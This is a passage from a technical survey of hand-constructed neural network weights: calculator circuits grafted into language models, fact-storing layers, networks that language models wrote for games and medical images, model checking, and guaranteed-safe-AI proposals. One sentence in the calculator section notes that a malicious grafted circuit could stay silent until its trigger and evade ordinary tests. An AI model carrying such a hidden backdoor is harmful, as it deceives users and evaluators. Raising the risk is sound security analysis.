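Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added calculators to two open language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. Someone grafting a circuit has to work with the model as it is, whereas compilers such as Tracr build the whole transformer and can leave out anything that would disturb a circuit.

Normalisation causes the most trouble. Before each layer, these models divide every position's list of numbers by its root mean square. A circuit's value of 7 arrives as 7λ, where λ depends on everything else in the list. Because λ can vary more than 250-fold, a fixed threshold of 6.5 does not work. The circuit can also carry a reference value of 1, which arrives as λ. Dividing by it would recover the 7, but a feed-forward layer cannot divide. Each of its neurons multiplies two weighted sums, one of which first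 goes through SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and the neurons have no biases. Sah proves that no single such layer can compute a threshold for every λ, because its output shrinks at least as fast as λ² when λ approaches zero.

The solution uses an identity that holds for any v and any positive r, with the integral taken over all u:

(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘr)·(−eᵘv) du = v/r

Multiplying both r and v by λ has the same effect as shifting u by ln λ, and a shift does not change an integral over the whole line. The layer replaces the integral with a sum over up to 39 neurons, each with weights 1.73 times as large as the one before. A 250-fold change in λ moves the pattern by about ten neurons. The gaps between the neurons add a relative error of less than 0.000007, and cutting the sum off at both ends adds a little more.

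Moving digits between positions is also awkward. Granite's attention encodes positions by rotating queries and keys, so a circuit's score for a position is a weighted sum of cosines that depends on its distance. With positive weights, some wrong distances still score 0.61 or more when the right one scores 1. Sah allowed negative weights, which brought the scores of all wrong distances up to 1,024 below −0.35. When a head has nothing to read, it attends to its own position, which holds a zero. Qwen mostly uses a recurrent layer instead of attention. In that layer, Sah switched off the circuit's share of the recurrent memory and moved digits with a short filter, which reaches three positions back and can be chained to reach nine.

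The lists have no unused space either. Their values vary in every direction, and clearing K directions removes variance equal to at least the sum of the K smallest variances. When Sah cleared directions in Granite to make room, the calculator still got 97.5% of the problems right, but the model's perplexity rose from 14 to 1,743. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.) Sah instead lengthened the lists from 2,560 numbers to 3,700 in Granite and 5,115 in Qwen, and the learned weights read and write only the original 2,560.

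Normalisation still averages over the longer list. In Granite, 1,140 extra entries close to zero lower the root mean square by a factor of √(2,560/3,700), or 0.83, which would make the learned values 20% too large. Multiplying the learned normalisation weights by 0.83 corrects this. Without the correction, perplexity in one comparison rose from 42 to 82 for Granite and from 30 to 276 for Qwen. With the correction, the remaining relative change in one layer is at most about half the ratio of the circuit's squared size to that of the learned part, so a circuit with 1% of the squared size changes the learned values by at most about 0.5%. Sah proves this bound for a single normalisation. The effect of these small changes on the model's language after 30 or 40 layers has to be measured.

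Another obstacle is that Qwen uses the same table to turn tokens into numbers and to score possible next tokens, so a mark that identifies a token as the digit 7 would also raise the score of 7 as the next token. Sah stores each mark twice and multiplies the copies by 255 and −255 just before the scoring, so their effects on the score cancel. Rounding can leave a small remainder, but in float32 it changes a score by at most about 0.01, regardless of the order of addition.

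### Six-digit arithmetic

The finished calculators add, subtract and multiply signed whole numbers of up to six digits, although they multiply only if the two numbers are short enough together. They have 1.33 million nonzero weights in Granite and 2.39 million in Qwen, less than 0.06% of either model. Sah tested them in bfloat16, in which such models usually run, on 1,200 problems:

| What counts as correct | Granite | Qwen |
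|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model: the number in the text | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| With the graft: the digits written by the circuit | 99.17% | 100% |
| With the graft: the number in the text | 97.08% | 99.50% |

Sah compares the grafted models' 99.17% and 100% with 42.2% and 61.7% for the same models after fine-tuning (further training) on 12,800 arithmetic examples. The graft clearly did better, but the fine-tuning was a weak baseline. It lasted only 400 steps and seems to have made Qwen worse, since Sah's comparison lists the unmodified model at 73.7%. An ordinary calculator program outside the model scored 100% without changing any weights. Sah justifies the graft by arguing that some regulated or isolated systems cannot allow a model to run outside code.

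The circuit finds carries by comparing totals of up to 81 with thresholds such as 9.5 and 19.5, so an error below 0.5 cannot change a carry. Sah proves that the error stays below 0.15 in float32 arithmetic, or below 0.24 if the weights are stored in bfloat16. In bfloat16 arithmetic, the guarantee holds only for totals up to 28. Neighbouring numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart in that format, and the worst-case error for a total of 81 is 1.43. The guarantee therefore does not cover the 100% observed for Qwen, and in Granite about 1% of carries did flip.

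Running only the circuit in float32 fixes this, and it adds little overhead because the circuit is small. Granite's circuit then also wrote every digit correctly, and the learned weights could be compressed to four bits each. However, the theorems, which Sah proved by hand, cover only the circuit's separate parts. The evidence that the assembled calculator is correct comes from tests.

### Switching on, and being understood

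The calculator has a built-in trigger that detects two whole numbers, an operator and an equals sign. The calculator stays off if the input contains a dollar sign, a decimal point or a chain of several operations. While it is off, its gates output exactly zero, a result Sah derives from how standard libraries calculate SiLU. Compiler settings that speed up arithmetic by approximating it can break this property.

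Testing is also needed to check whether the pattern catches the right texts. The circuits stayed off for all 11,134 texts that should not trigger them, including near misses such as dates and program code. The pattern does miss some texts it should catch. In "888+-25=", the tokenizer merges the plus and minus signs into one token, so the circuit stays off and the model answers on its own. A cautious trigger seems the right choice, because a missed problem leaves the user no worse off than without the circuit.

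A trained model can fail to use a correct answer from a circuit placed inside it. Granite normally writes numbers in chunks of up to three digits, so 1245 is "1" followed by "245", but an early version of the calculator wrote one digit at a time. With this version, the number of school word problems that Granite solved fell from 41 to 22 out of 60, although the calculator's arithmetic was right in 18 of the 19 new failures. Granite read "6" and "4" as 6.4, and turned 1245 into 1.2.4.5. After a correct 5 × 250 = 1250, it wrote "Wait, that's wrong". The unmodified Granite made the same kinds of mistakes when Sah gave it some of the same single-digit tokens, so the new weights were not the cause.

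Once the calculator wrote numbers in the usual chunks, Granite solved 42 of the 60. A smaller problem remained, which was that Granite sometimes kept writing digits after the circuit had finished the answer. For 5284 + −57, the circuit writes 5227 and switches off, and Granite sometimes appends the last two digits of 5284, producing 522784. This error occurred in about 2.3% of equations with no surrounding text and accounts for most of the gap between 99.17% and 97.08%.

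The grafts did not noticeably harm the models otherwise. On 4,392 reasoning and long-text questions, accuracy went from 56.5% to 56.9% for Granite and from 66.1% to 66.4% for Qwen. Sah points out that this is also a security problem, because a malicious circuit could output exactly zero until it meets its trigger, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal it.

### A trained story generator as the circuit

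Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, also added a circuit to a Qwen model, but their circuit is a small trained network that writes children's stories one character at a time. It occupies 40 new layers in front of the 24 original ones.

The host model runs in bfloat16, which represents every whole number exactly only up to 256, so Chawla and Dhiman trained the story generator to keep its whole numbers within that limit. The generator's hidden neurons output only 0 or 1, and its weights are small whole numbers. Each first-layer neuron, for example, adds 24 table entries between −7 and 7, so its total lies between −168 and 168, and the model can compute the integer threshold ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) without rounding. This argument applies to every possible story. Chawla and Dhiman also compared the merged model with a separate whole-number version of the generator, and the two wrote identical text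 in runs of 300 characters. They note that these checks are not exhaustive.

The compiled generator is exact only in the sense that it does what the separate one does. Neither has a specification of a good story. The generator loses track of who is who within a few sentences, and it predicts unseen stories less well than a comparable small model (1.145 bits per character against 0.894, where lower is better). The restrictions that make it exact are a plausible cause, though the researchers did not test them one by one. But the host needs only one token per character, compared with about 25,000 in an earlier project that ran the comparable model as a program on a processor compiled into Qwen.

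To decide when to call the generator, a program prompts the host with the question of whether the message requests a story, then compares the host's scores for "yes" and "no". This method classified 56 of 60 messages correctly. The four errors were all false positives: requests for a haiku, a limerick and the history of the Eiffel Tower, and a question about a story the user had read. With a larger host, all 60 were correct. Sah's trigger could in principle be proved correct, because "two numbers, an operator and an equals sign" is a rule about tokens. Nobody has such a rule for story requests, so this decision has to be learned.

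### Layers that store facts

Language models store much of their factual knowledge in feed-forward layers, and researchers have derived weights for such layers directly. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) treat a fact as a key paired with a value. For example, the key might be the list of numbers that represents France, and the value the list that represents Paris. A layer stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other.

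The simplest construction uses keys with a single 1 and a single −1. For the key (1, 0, −1), ReLU leaves (1, 0, 0), which selects the first row of a table of weights. If that row is (0, 0, −5), its dot product with the key is 5. Each pair of positions for the 1 and −1 has its own table entry, so the designer can set each key's output to any number. For general keys, the method fixes some weights at random and solves linear equations for the rest. A solution exists for almost every set of keys if there are at least as many unknowns as facts.

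Computing every entry of the value in this way would take too many weights, so the layer computes a short code, which a random matrix expands into a close enough approximation of the value. If the values are reasonably distinct, the number of weights grows in proportion to F·log V for F facts with V possible values. No method can make it grow more slowly, since 1,000 arbitrary choices among 1,000 values contain about 10,000 bits. Layers trained by gradient descent to store the same facts were still about 20 times smaller.

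A random matrix works with a probability of more than two thirds. A designer can compute the scores for every key and draw another matrix if one fails, which gives a complete certificate for the exact keys. In a transformer, however, the layer receives its keys from attention, which mixes in something from the other tokens. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, therefore analysed the margin, the amount by which the right value's score exceeds the next best. If the margin is γ, and an error of size e in the key can change the difference between two scores by at most Le, the answer stays right as long as

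e < γ/L

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 10, the key can be off by up to 0.05. Garcia and colleagues prove that a transformer block can store facts at the best possible rate if the errors from attention stay below a limit of this kind. The trained attention therefore affects whether the guarantee applies, as well as which fact the layer looks up. The largest possible error grew with the number of irrelevant tokens around the key.

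These experiments reverse Sah's arrangement, since the constructed layer stays fixed and training adapts the attention to it. Dugan and colleagues also had to simplify the transformer, partly by removing residual connections and fixing two of the attention matrices so that attention passed keys on unchanged. The one-layer transformers then retrieved more than 99% of the facts, even after the researchers swapped in a layer with different facts. However, the adjustments that let a layer hold more facts also made it more sensitive to errors in the key.

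Replacing a whole layer can edit facts with few side effects. Garcia and colleagues used this method to change 10% of the facts about books and their authors, and scored 0.999 on a measure of correct edits without side effects, compared with 0.550 for the best existing method. They trained the replacement layer in this test, but a constructed one also stayed above 0.98. These results are all for one-layer transformers, and extending the method to the many layers of a real language model remains open work.

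A dense layer may be the wrong place to store facts that need to be edited individually. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked language models to write weights for answering school science questions. When free to choose the design, the models wrote one fact per row of a sparse table, and deleting one line of the text used to build the table changed only one or two of 3,530 answers on average. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the same facts into a transformer, the result did worse than a keyword search of the text, and edits no longer reliably stayed local. The best tables answered 54.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.1% for a small pretrained language model fine-tuned for the task.

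### Training a constructed network further

Towell and Shavlik trained their compiled rules because the rules were wrong. Their method turns "A and B" into a sigmoid neuron with two weights of 4 and a bias of −6. The total is 2 when both conditions hold, which gives an output of 0.88, and −2 when only one holds, which gives 0.12. In their best-known test, the rules came from biologists' descriptions of promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene. The rules alone recognised none of the 53 promoters among 106 examples. After training, the network made 4 errors on held-out examples, compared with 8 for a network that started from random weights.

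A proof that this network still followed its rules would also have shown that it was useless. Training also easily invalidates such proofs. The neuron computes "A and B" only as long as each weight is smaller than 6 and the two add up to more than 6. If training raises the second weight to 7, condition B alone gives a total of 1 and an output of 0.73. An engineer could check these inequalities after training, or restrict the training so that they always hold, but ordinary gradient descent does nothing to preserve them.

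Even limited training can change how a constructed network works. To shrink their compiled transformers, Lindner and colleagues froze all the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that compressed the list of numbers at each position into a shorter one. The training penalised wrong outputs and any difference from the original network's layer outputs. For the program that computes the fraction of letters that are x, 6 numbers per position were enough to replace the original 14. The matrix mostly kept the important variables separate and dropped the coordinates for the letters a, b and c, which the program does not need to tell apart.

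After compression, Tracr's sorting network reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The compiled network marks a number's place in the sorted order with a 1 in one of several coordinates, while the compressed network appeared to store the place as the size of a single number. The compiler's labels therefore no longer accurately described the network, and a proof that relied on them would have failed. Someone could still verify a small compressed network by running it on every permitted input, since Tracr allows only finitely many, but the resulting certificate would not rely on the derivation.

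*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) repeated the compression with an extra ReLU and estimated how many separate features the networks used. The count fell to 12 for sequence reversal, where the compiled network has 45 coordinates, and to 10 for sorting. Networks of the same shape trained from scratch had the same counts, so by this measure, at least, compression removed the difference between compiled and trained networks.

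Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, used a compiled network only as a teacher. They trained GPT-2-large, an older language model, so that a linear map of its internal values matched the values inside a Tracr network, while it also learned to give correct answers and to keep its behaviour on ordinary text. On examples like those in training, it scored 99.9% at recognising balanced brackets, 99.2% at counting and 95.0% at addition. Adding noise to the copied variables hurt its answers more than adding noise elsewhere, so the model did use them. But ordinary fine-tuning without the teacher scored at least as well on all three tasks, including 99.7% on addition. Tests on unfamiliar inputs were mixed:

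| Unfamiliar input | With the compiled teacher | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, three times the length | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets, almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Sums with long chains of carries | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Sums of four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting, three times the length | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The bracket results suggest that the model can learn something of the teacher's general method, but the addition results show that it may gain little of the teacher's correctness. Vergara-Browne and Soto describe this as a big limitation, since a fully transferred algorithm should work on all inputs. The model also has no separate trigger for using the copied variables. It learns when to use them, so only tests can show whether it does so for a given text.

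### A derived memory inside a learned network

A recurrent network has to compress everything it has read into a fixed list of numbers. The Legendre Memory Unit, which Voelker, Kajić and Eliasmith published in 2019, does this with mathematically derived matrices. It keeps a polynomial approximation of its input over the last θ seconds. If it stores two numbers, m₀ and m₁, the polynomial is a straight line, and the input from s seconds ago is approximately m₀ + m₁(2s/θ − 1), where m₀ is the average over the window and m₁ describes the slope.

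As time passes, a new value enters the window and the oldest one leaves. The average therefore changes at a rate of (newest − oldest)/θ. The memory does not have the oldest value, so it uses its own estimate, m₀ + m₁, which gives

θ·dm₀/dt = u − m₀ − m₁

A similar argument for the slope gives

θ·dm₁/dt = 3m₀ − 3m₁ − 3u

Suppose θ is one second and the input u equals the time in seconds. At five seconds, m₀ = 4.5 and m₁ = −0.5 reproduce both the newest value, 5, and the oldest, 4. With these values, the equations make m₀ rise by 1 per second and leave m₁ unchanged, as a steadily rising input requires. A memory of d numbers is exact for any polynomial input of degree below d, once the effects of the memory's starting values have died away. For other inputs it is an approximation, and a poor one just after a sudden jump.

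In a complete network, learned weights determine what goes into this memory and how its contents are used. The memory updates at every step, so nothing needs to call it at the right moment, but the learned weights may give it the wrong signal to store. The mathematics covers how well the memory stores its input, while the usefulness of the whole network is measured by testing. For instance, the unit achieved 97.15% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits from pixels that arrive one at a time in a scrambled order.

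HiPPO, a framework that Gu, Dao and colleagues published in 2020, derives such equations for several definitions of a good memory. The Legendre Memory Unit is one case. Another case stores the polynomial that best fits the entire history so far, instead of a sliding window. Its equation divides the rate of change by the time elapsed, so the memory changes more and more slowly.

S4, a 2021 network for long sequences, took its starting matrix from the HiPPO equation but dropped the division by time, so the original theorem no longer applied as stated. Later analysis showed that the modified memory still approximates the past, with exponentially less weight on older inputs. Training could also change the matrix. When Gu, Goel and Ré replaced a random starting matrix with the HiPPO matrix, accuracy at recognising digits pixel by pixel rose from 60% to 98%.

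Later models did not need the exact HiPPO matrix. In 2022, researchers found that diagonal matrices, in which each number in the memory fades or oscillates independently, worked about as well as the full one. In 2023, Orvieto and colleagues matched S4 on standard long-sequence tests using random diagonal values, chosen so that the memory fades slowly. Gu and Dao's Mamba, a language model from the same year, starts with fading rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in their comparison random rates gave the same perplexity. The HiPPO matrix probably helped because it supplied a suitable range of fading rates, which later models got from simpler choices. A memory with random rates is not built to approximate a stated function of the past, so it has no error bound that training could invalidate.

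## Targets that nobody can write down

A derivation can prove that a network computes its target function, but not that people want that function. Language models that write weights are a good test of how much this matters, because researchers have given the same models some tasks with a known rule and others without one.

### Breakout

Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for networks that play MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. In one of them, Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Astra received the game's rules and source code, and had to write all 20,486 weights in a single reply without running any code. Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming* that the network averaged 517 points over 1,000 games. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to earn more points.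 In two other games, the written networks each scored 53, while the trained ones scored 55 and 89.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the work in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, where three new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. They also made two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Astra's network for the standard game scored almost nothing on these, but the networks Astra wrote for them averaged 515, so Astra was not recalling a network it had seen. The researchers think the trained network's 25 points are a weak baseline, since others have trained networks to about 679 points on this game, though perhaps under different conditions.

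The original Breakout network has only 815 nonzero weights and uses six neurons in its first layer. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The Turing researchers gave the weights of an Astra network to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions, and asked each to translate them into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

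The prompt specified a goal, a network that plays well, rather than an input-output rule. Astra chose the rule, which was to move to where the ball will land. The decompiled programs are strong evidence that the network follows this rule, and a proof would probably be easy because the neurons that determine the move always switch fully on or off. But the proof would not show that the rule is good. The network has no connections to the bricks, so it cannot aim at them, and a Python program that Astra wrote for the same game averaged 696 points. The researchers also had the models decompile a network by the older Claude Opus 4.5. Those programs also matched their network in every state tested, but that network scored 1 point.

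### Handwritten digits

Nobody has a rule of this kind for recognising handwritten digits. The Turing researchers asked Astra for a digit network under the same conditions, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and no access to images. The three networks it wrote got 56%, 47% and 46% of the test images right. They detect strokes, loops and patches of ink, then compare these with several imagined ways of drawing each digit. They recognised at least 74% of zeros and ones but at most 23% of nines.

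A network of the same design trained on 60,000 images got 97% right. A much simpler method, which compares each image with the average image of each digit, got 82%. This second comparison helps to show what Astra lacked. Suppose the method picks the digit k whose average image μₖ has the smallest squared distance from the image x. That is the same as picking the largest value of

μₖ·x − ½ μₖ·μₖ

which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Ten such scores need 20 neurons in each hidden layer (two per score, to carry negative values), and Astra had 32. The network was therefore large enough to match the template method. But Astra would have had to know the ten average images, and those come from data.

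The experiment took away the rule, the data and the tools at once, so it cannot show how much each matters. Toumbourou changed some of these conditions. Claude Fable 5.2, another language model, wrote code that set the 5,994 weights of a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. After each attempt, it received the network's accuracy on 10,000 training images and a table of which digits the network confused. After 50 attempts, the networks from three runs scored 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% on new images.

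In the best run, the first attempt was right on 71% of the images before any feedback. So a language model can exceed 50% from general knowledge, although the writer, the type of network and the permission to use code all differed from the Turing experiment. The rise from 71% to 91% depended on labelled images, which replaced the missing rule.

### Medical images and photographs

Medicine is a harder case than digits because textbooks contain rules for reading images. In *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging*, Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues (2026) had Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 write small networks for seven medical imaging tasks in a single reply, without tools or images. They measured performance by AUC, which for a yes-or-no task is the chance that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

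On six tasks with X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans, Opus's networks averaged 0.719 and Astra's averaged 0.711. The same network trained on 256 labelled images scored 0.828. With no labelled examples for either, the written networks beat a medical image model with about 400 million parameters on five of the six tasks.

The seventh task was to tell from an MRI scan whether a uterus bends forwards or backwards. The medical definition refers to the angle between the cervical canal and the cavity of the uterus. Astra's networks applied this definition literally, comparing the direction of edges in the upper part of the image with their direction in the lower part. The design relied on the canal being in the lower part, but the cropped images are not laid out that way. The networks' average AUC was 0.136, so they ranked about 86% of pairs the wrong way round. Opus used the direction of edges across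 the whole image and reached 0.764, while training on 117 labelled images gave 0.996. Testing Astra's networks on a few labelled scans would have revealed the problem, whereas proving that they computed the intended comparison would not.

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* also provides evidence, from tasks that include building, repairing and merging small networks. Astra passed all 448 instances in which the supplied weights and the specification determine the right answer. It passed 514 of 742 (69%) when the answer depended on real data that it could not see. On tasks that required building a network, it passed 85 of 85 instances of the first kind and 19 of 41 of the second.

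In one of these tasks, a proof covers only part of the problem. Astra had to change the last layer of a photo classifier so that two similar-looking breeds became one class. It used the average of the two breeds' weights, or something close to an average, and failed on all ten networks. If a photo of the first breed scores 6 for that breed, 2 for the second and 5 for another class, the average gives the new class only 4, so the other class wins. Taking the larger of the two weights for each feature works better. The features are never negative, so the new class always scores at least as high as either breed did, which here means at least 6. This proof holds for every possible photo, yet the method passed on only eight of the ten networks. The larger weights can also raise the new class's score on photos of other breeds, and how often that changes the answer depends on the photos.

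The gap between the two kinds of task can narrow. Astra passed 1 of 15 photograph instances chosen because it did badly on them, and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 14. Written models can also beat trained ones when people can put the relevant knowledge into sentences. On the science questions of Ok and Lee, the best small network trained from scratch on 3,358 questions got 33% right, well below the best written table. Language models may well become good at writing networks for tasks without a rule, but there would still be no specification to prove those networks against.

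### Checking a policy against a model of its world

For a game or a robot, people can often say what should happen without saying which action to take in each state. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes a way to use such requirements to verify networks that choose actions. A language model writes the network. The user supplies a model of the environment, which lists its states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every result. The user also gives a requirement, such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.8".

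Once the network has fixed an action for every state, the outcome depends only on chance, and a program called Storm can calculate the probability that the requirement holds. Suppose each move from a state reaches the goal with probability 0.6, ends in a hole with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The probability p of eventually reaching the goal then satisfies p = 0.6 + 0.3p, so p is about 0.86. Storm solves such equations for all reachable states together. The result covers every possible sequence of events in the model, whereas a simulation would sample only some.

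Gross tested two language models on three small environments, with three runs each. On the first attempt, all 18 networks reached the best probability that any policy could achieve. In one environment, a simplified stock market, a trader starts with 5 units of money and needs to reach 50, and the networks succeed with probability 1. Prices in this market rise or fall by one step at a time, and buying makes a rise more likely than a fall. The calculation is correct for this market, but it doesn't mean that a real trader would be certain to multiply their money by ten.

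The requirement can be just as misleading. In another environment, a taxi picks up and delivers passengers on a grid and has to refuel on the way. Six networks met the stated requirement, which was to complete two jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked them on three jobs, four succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The requirement did not cover what the taxi does after the second delivery. Two of the six also broke a rule against carrying a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel, which nobody had stated to the language model.

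Gross then made the fuel rule part of the requirement, and all six new runs produced a network that met it. In one run, the first network met the rule but chose an optimal action in only 38% of the environment's states. The language model used a list of correct actions to raise this to 98%, but the probability of meeting the rule fell from 1 to 0. The remaining mistakes were evidently in states that mattered for the rule. Another round of corrections, based on Storm's result, restored the probability to 1. Counting correct actions is therefore a poor substitute for checking the requirement.

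The guarantee also depends on a rule applied outside the network. If the network selects an unavailable action, the checking program replaces it with the first available action in alphabetical order. Storm verifies the network together with this rule, so anyone who uses the network elsewhere needs to include the rule or verify the network again.

### Faulty and missing specifications

The taxi and the MRI scans had faulty specifications. The rule stated for the taxi was incomplete, and the one for the MRI scans did not fit the images. The digits have no specification, and that problem needs a different response.

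A faulty specification is as easy to certify as a correct one, and the certificate may make matters worse if people take it as a reason to test less. But others can examine a written rule by comparing it with known cases, asking an expert to review it, or checking a finished network against extra rules, which is how Gross found the fuel problem.

Without a specification, there is nothing to certify a network against, so developers have to rely on tests with real data. A substitute specification would be faulty, even if a network provably met it. For example, someone could define a seven as a horizontal stroke on top of a slanted stroke and prove that a network detects exactly that shape. The proof would be sound, but some people's sevens don't fit the definition, and some handwritten ones do. Users could easily mistake it for a proof that the network recognizes sevens.

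### Why use a network at all?

Someone who can write the target function as a program may have no reason to turn it into weights. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) says that writing weights directly is like writing machine code by hand. Language models can write machine code, but writing source code and compiling it works better.

The evidence supports this for the games. Maier noted that the original experiments lacked an obvious baseline, which was the same strategy written as ordinary code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* supplied something close to it by asking each language model for a Python program and, separately, for a network:

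| Language model | Breakout, program | Breakout, network | Asterix, program | Asterix, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 580 | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 31 | 301 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 626 | 112 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 696 | 457 | 127 | 66 |

Each program score comes from a single run, and Opus 5.5's average for Breakout includes two zeros for runs that ended before it had written any weights. Even so, the programs did better in every case. They are also easier for people to read and change.

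Programs may be easier to verify too. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) compared rule lists written by language models with networks trained by reinforcement learning and with learned decision trees. The lists had 17 to 46 rules on average, while the networks had 5,400 to 7,800 parameters. The rule lists could be verified on more of the larger, unseen grid worlds than the networks or the decision trees could.

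Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that the program is simpler for a rule that stands alone, but they give three situations in which a network would still be useful.

One reason to use a neural network instead of an ordinary program is that the hardware is a fixed accelerator, a chip that can run neural networks but not arbitrary programs. This is a good reason when the chip is the only processor available, but most devices also have a general-purpose processor. Many accelerators use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so a certificate for float32 would not apply to them. The designer would have to derive the weights for the chip's own arithmetic.

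Another is a system that mixes learned and exact parts. Sah's calculators inside language models are an example, though an ordinary calculator outside the model did better. The reply is stronger where a system cannot call outside code, or where developers want to train the learned parts by passing gradients through the exact parts, whose weights stay fixed.

The third situation is a test bed with a known answer, such as the networks that Tracr compiles for testing interpretability tools. A Python program cannot replace a network there, which is probably the best reason to construct a network for a rule that one could simply program. However, constructed networks look very different from trained ones. Astra's Breakout networks use about 4% of their weights, with a median size of 10, whereas a trained network uses nearly all of them, with a median of 0.08. In the comparison on hard instances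 in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, each of the five commercial language models solved all nine instances with constructed weights, but only between 1 and 14 of the 15 that involved photographs. A tool that succeeds on constructed networks may therefore fail on trained ones.

### Verified code as the alternative

The physicist Max Tegmark takes the objection further in *Provably Safe AI* (2025), proposing that people should not deploy their most powerful neural networks at all. They should instead have the networks discover algorithms and write them as ordinary software. A person writes a formal specification, the AI writes the code and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small checker verifies the proof. The person does not need to read the code or the proof, and Tegmark says the checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

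Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured how well language models could do this. Their experiments used 10,868 of the benchmark's 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier), 44% in Rust with the verifier Verus, and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of supplying proof hints for an existing program, the reported success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that 96% is the share of tasks solved by at least one of several models, and that the best single model solved about 89%. All these figures are from September 2025, and current models would almost certainly do better.

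For a rule such as a tax schedule or a checksum, verified code looks like a better choice than a constructed network. Verifying it doesn't require reasoning about how weights are rounded or the order of additions in a layer, and programmers can maintain it. But both approaches require a person to write the right specification.

For tasks without a specification, Tegmark relies on the conjecture that a more intelligent neural network can export a larger share of its knowledge as code. The game results fit this loosely. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, wrote a Breakout program that scored 6, while the programs from models released in September 2026 scored over 600. However, these models were writing a strategy for a game whose source code they could read. The conjecture is about exporting what a network has learned from data, and the digit experiments suggest that this is harder.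 Working without examples, Astra wrote networks that recognised fewer than a quarter of nines. Claude Fable 5.2's first attempt recognised about 80% of them, but it got only 71% of all digits right. Even if a model exported an excellent digit recogniser as code, a verifier could prove that the code never crashes or always returns a digit from 0 to 9, but not that the digit is the one the writer meant.

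### Guaranteed safe AI

A broader proposal would require specifications for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches in which a system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Gross's taxi experiment is a tiny example, with the grid as the world model, the fuel rule as the safety specification and Storm as the verifier.

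This approach is attractive partly because a safety specification can be much shorter than a target function. Nobody can write down everything a good taxi driver does, but the fuel rule takes one line. Writing such rules can also expose problems that don't show up in a system's performance. The two networks that broke the fuel rule were perfect by the original measure, since they had completed their two jobs with probability 1.

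One serious objection is that nobody knows what to specify for the most capable systems. Goedecke, in a separate essay, calls the idea of solving alignment for language models incoherent because people cannot articulate what success would look like. Advocates of guaranteed safety can answer that they only need to describe the outcomes to rule out, not all of good behaviour. That answer is convincing for a taxi that must not run low on fuel, but less so for an assistant that must not mislead its users, since deciding whether a statement misleads someone may be at least as hard as recognising a digit without examples.

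Critics also doubt the world model. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes a gap between formal models and the real world, and the stock market in Gross's study shows how wide that gap can be. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for a model that covers all the future effects relevant to the safety specification, rather than a complete model of the world, and that errs on the side of caution where possible. In the taxi's world, for instance, the model could allow each move to use either one or two units of fuel. A policy that meets the fuel rule in every such case would be safe whichever figure is right.

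This caution can make the task harder or even impossible. A single job from the taxi's starting position already uses a full tank of 10 units, so allowing for two units per move would force extra stops and might leave no policy that passes. The model must also be small enough to check. Gross's environments have at most 16,496 states, and the modeller knew every rule in them. Engineers can often build cautious models of a machine with known physical limits, but for a system that talks to millions of people, nobody has a model of their responses that is both cautious enough to trust and precise enough to prove anything useful.

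## What can be proved about networks trained by gradient descent

People can specify only part of what a photo classifier should do, such as that it must still classify a slightly darker photo of a cat as a cat. For some trained networks, they can specify the whole target function. A trained network can also have a certificate, as the camera network does, but the proof is hard to find without a derivation to follow.

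### Why checking is hard in general

Verifying ReLU networks is hard in general, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017). Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, gives a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "x or y or not z", and asks whether any choice of values meets them all. The network has one neuron for each condition, which outputs 1 when the condition fails. For "x or y or not z", the neuron is

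ReLU(z − x − y)

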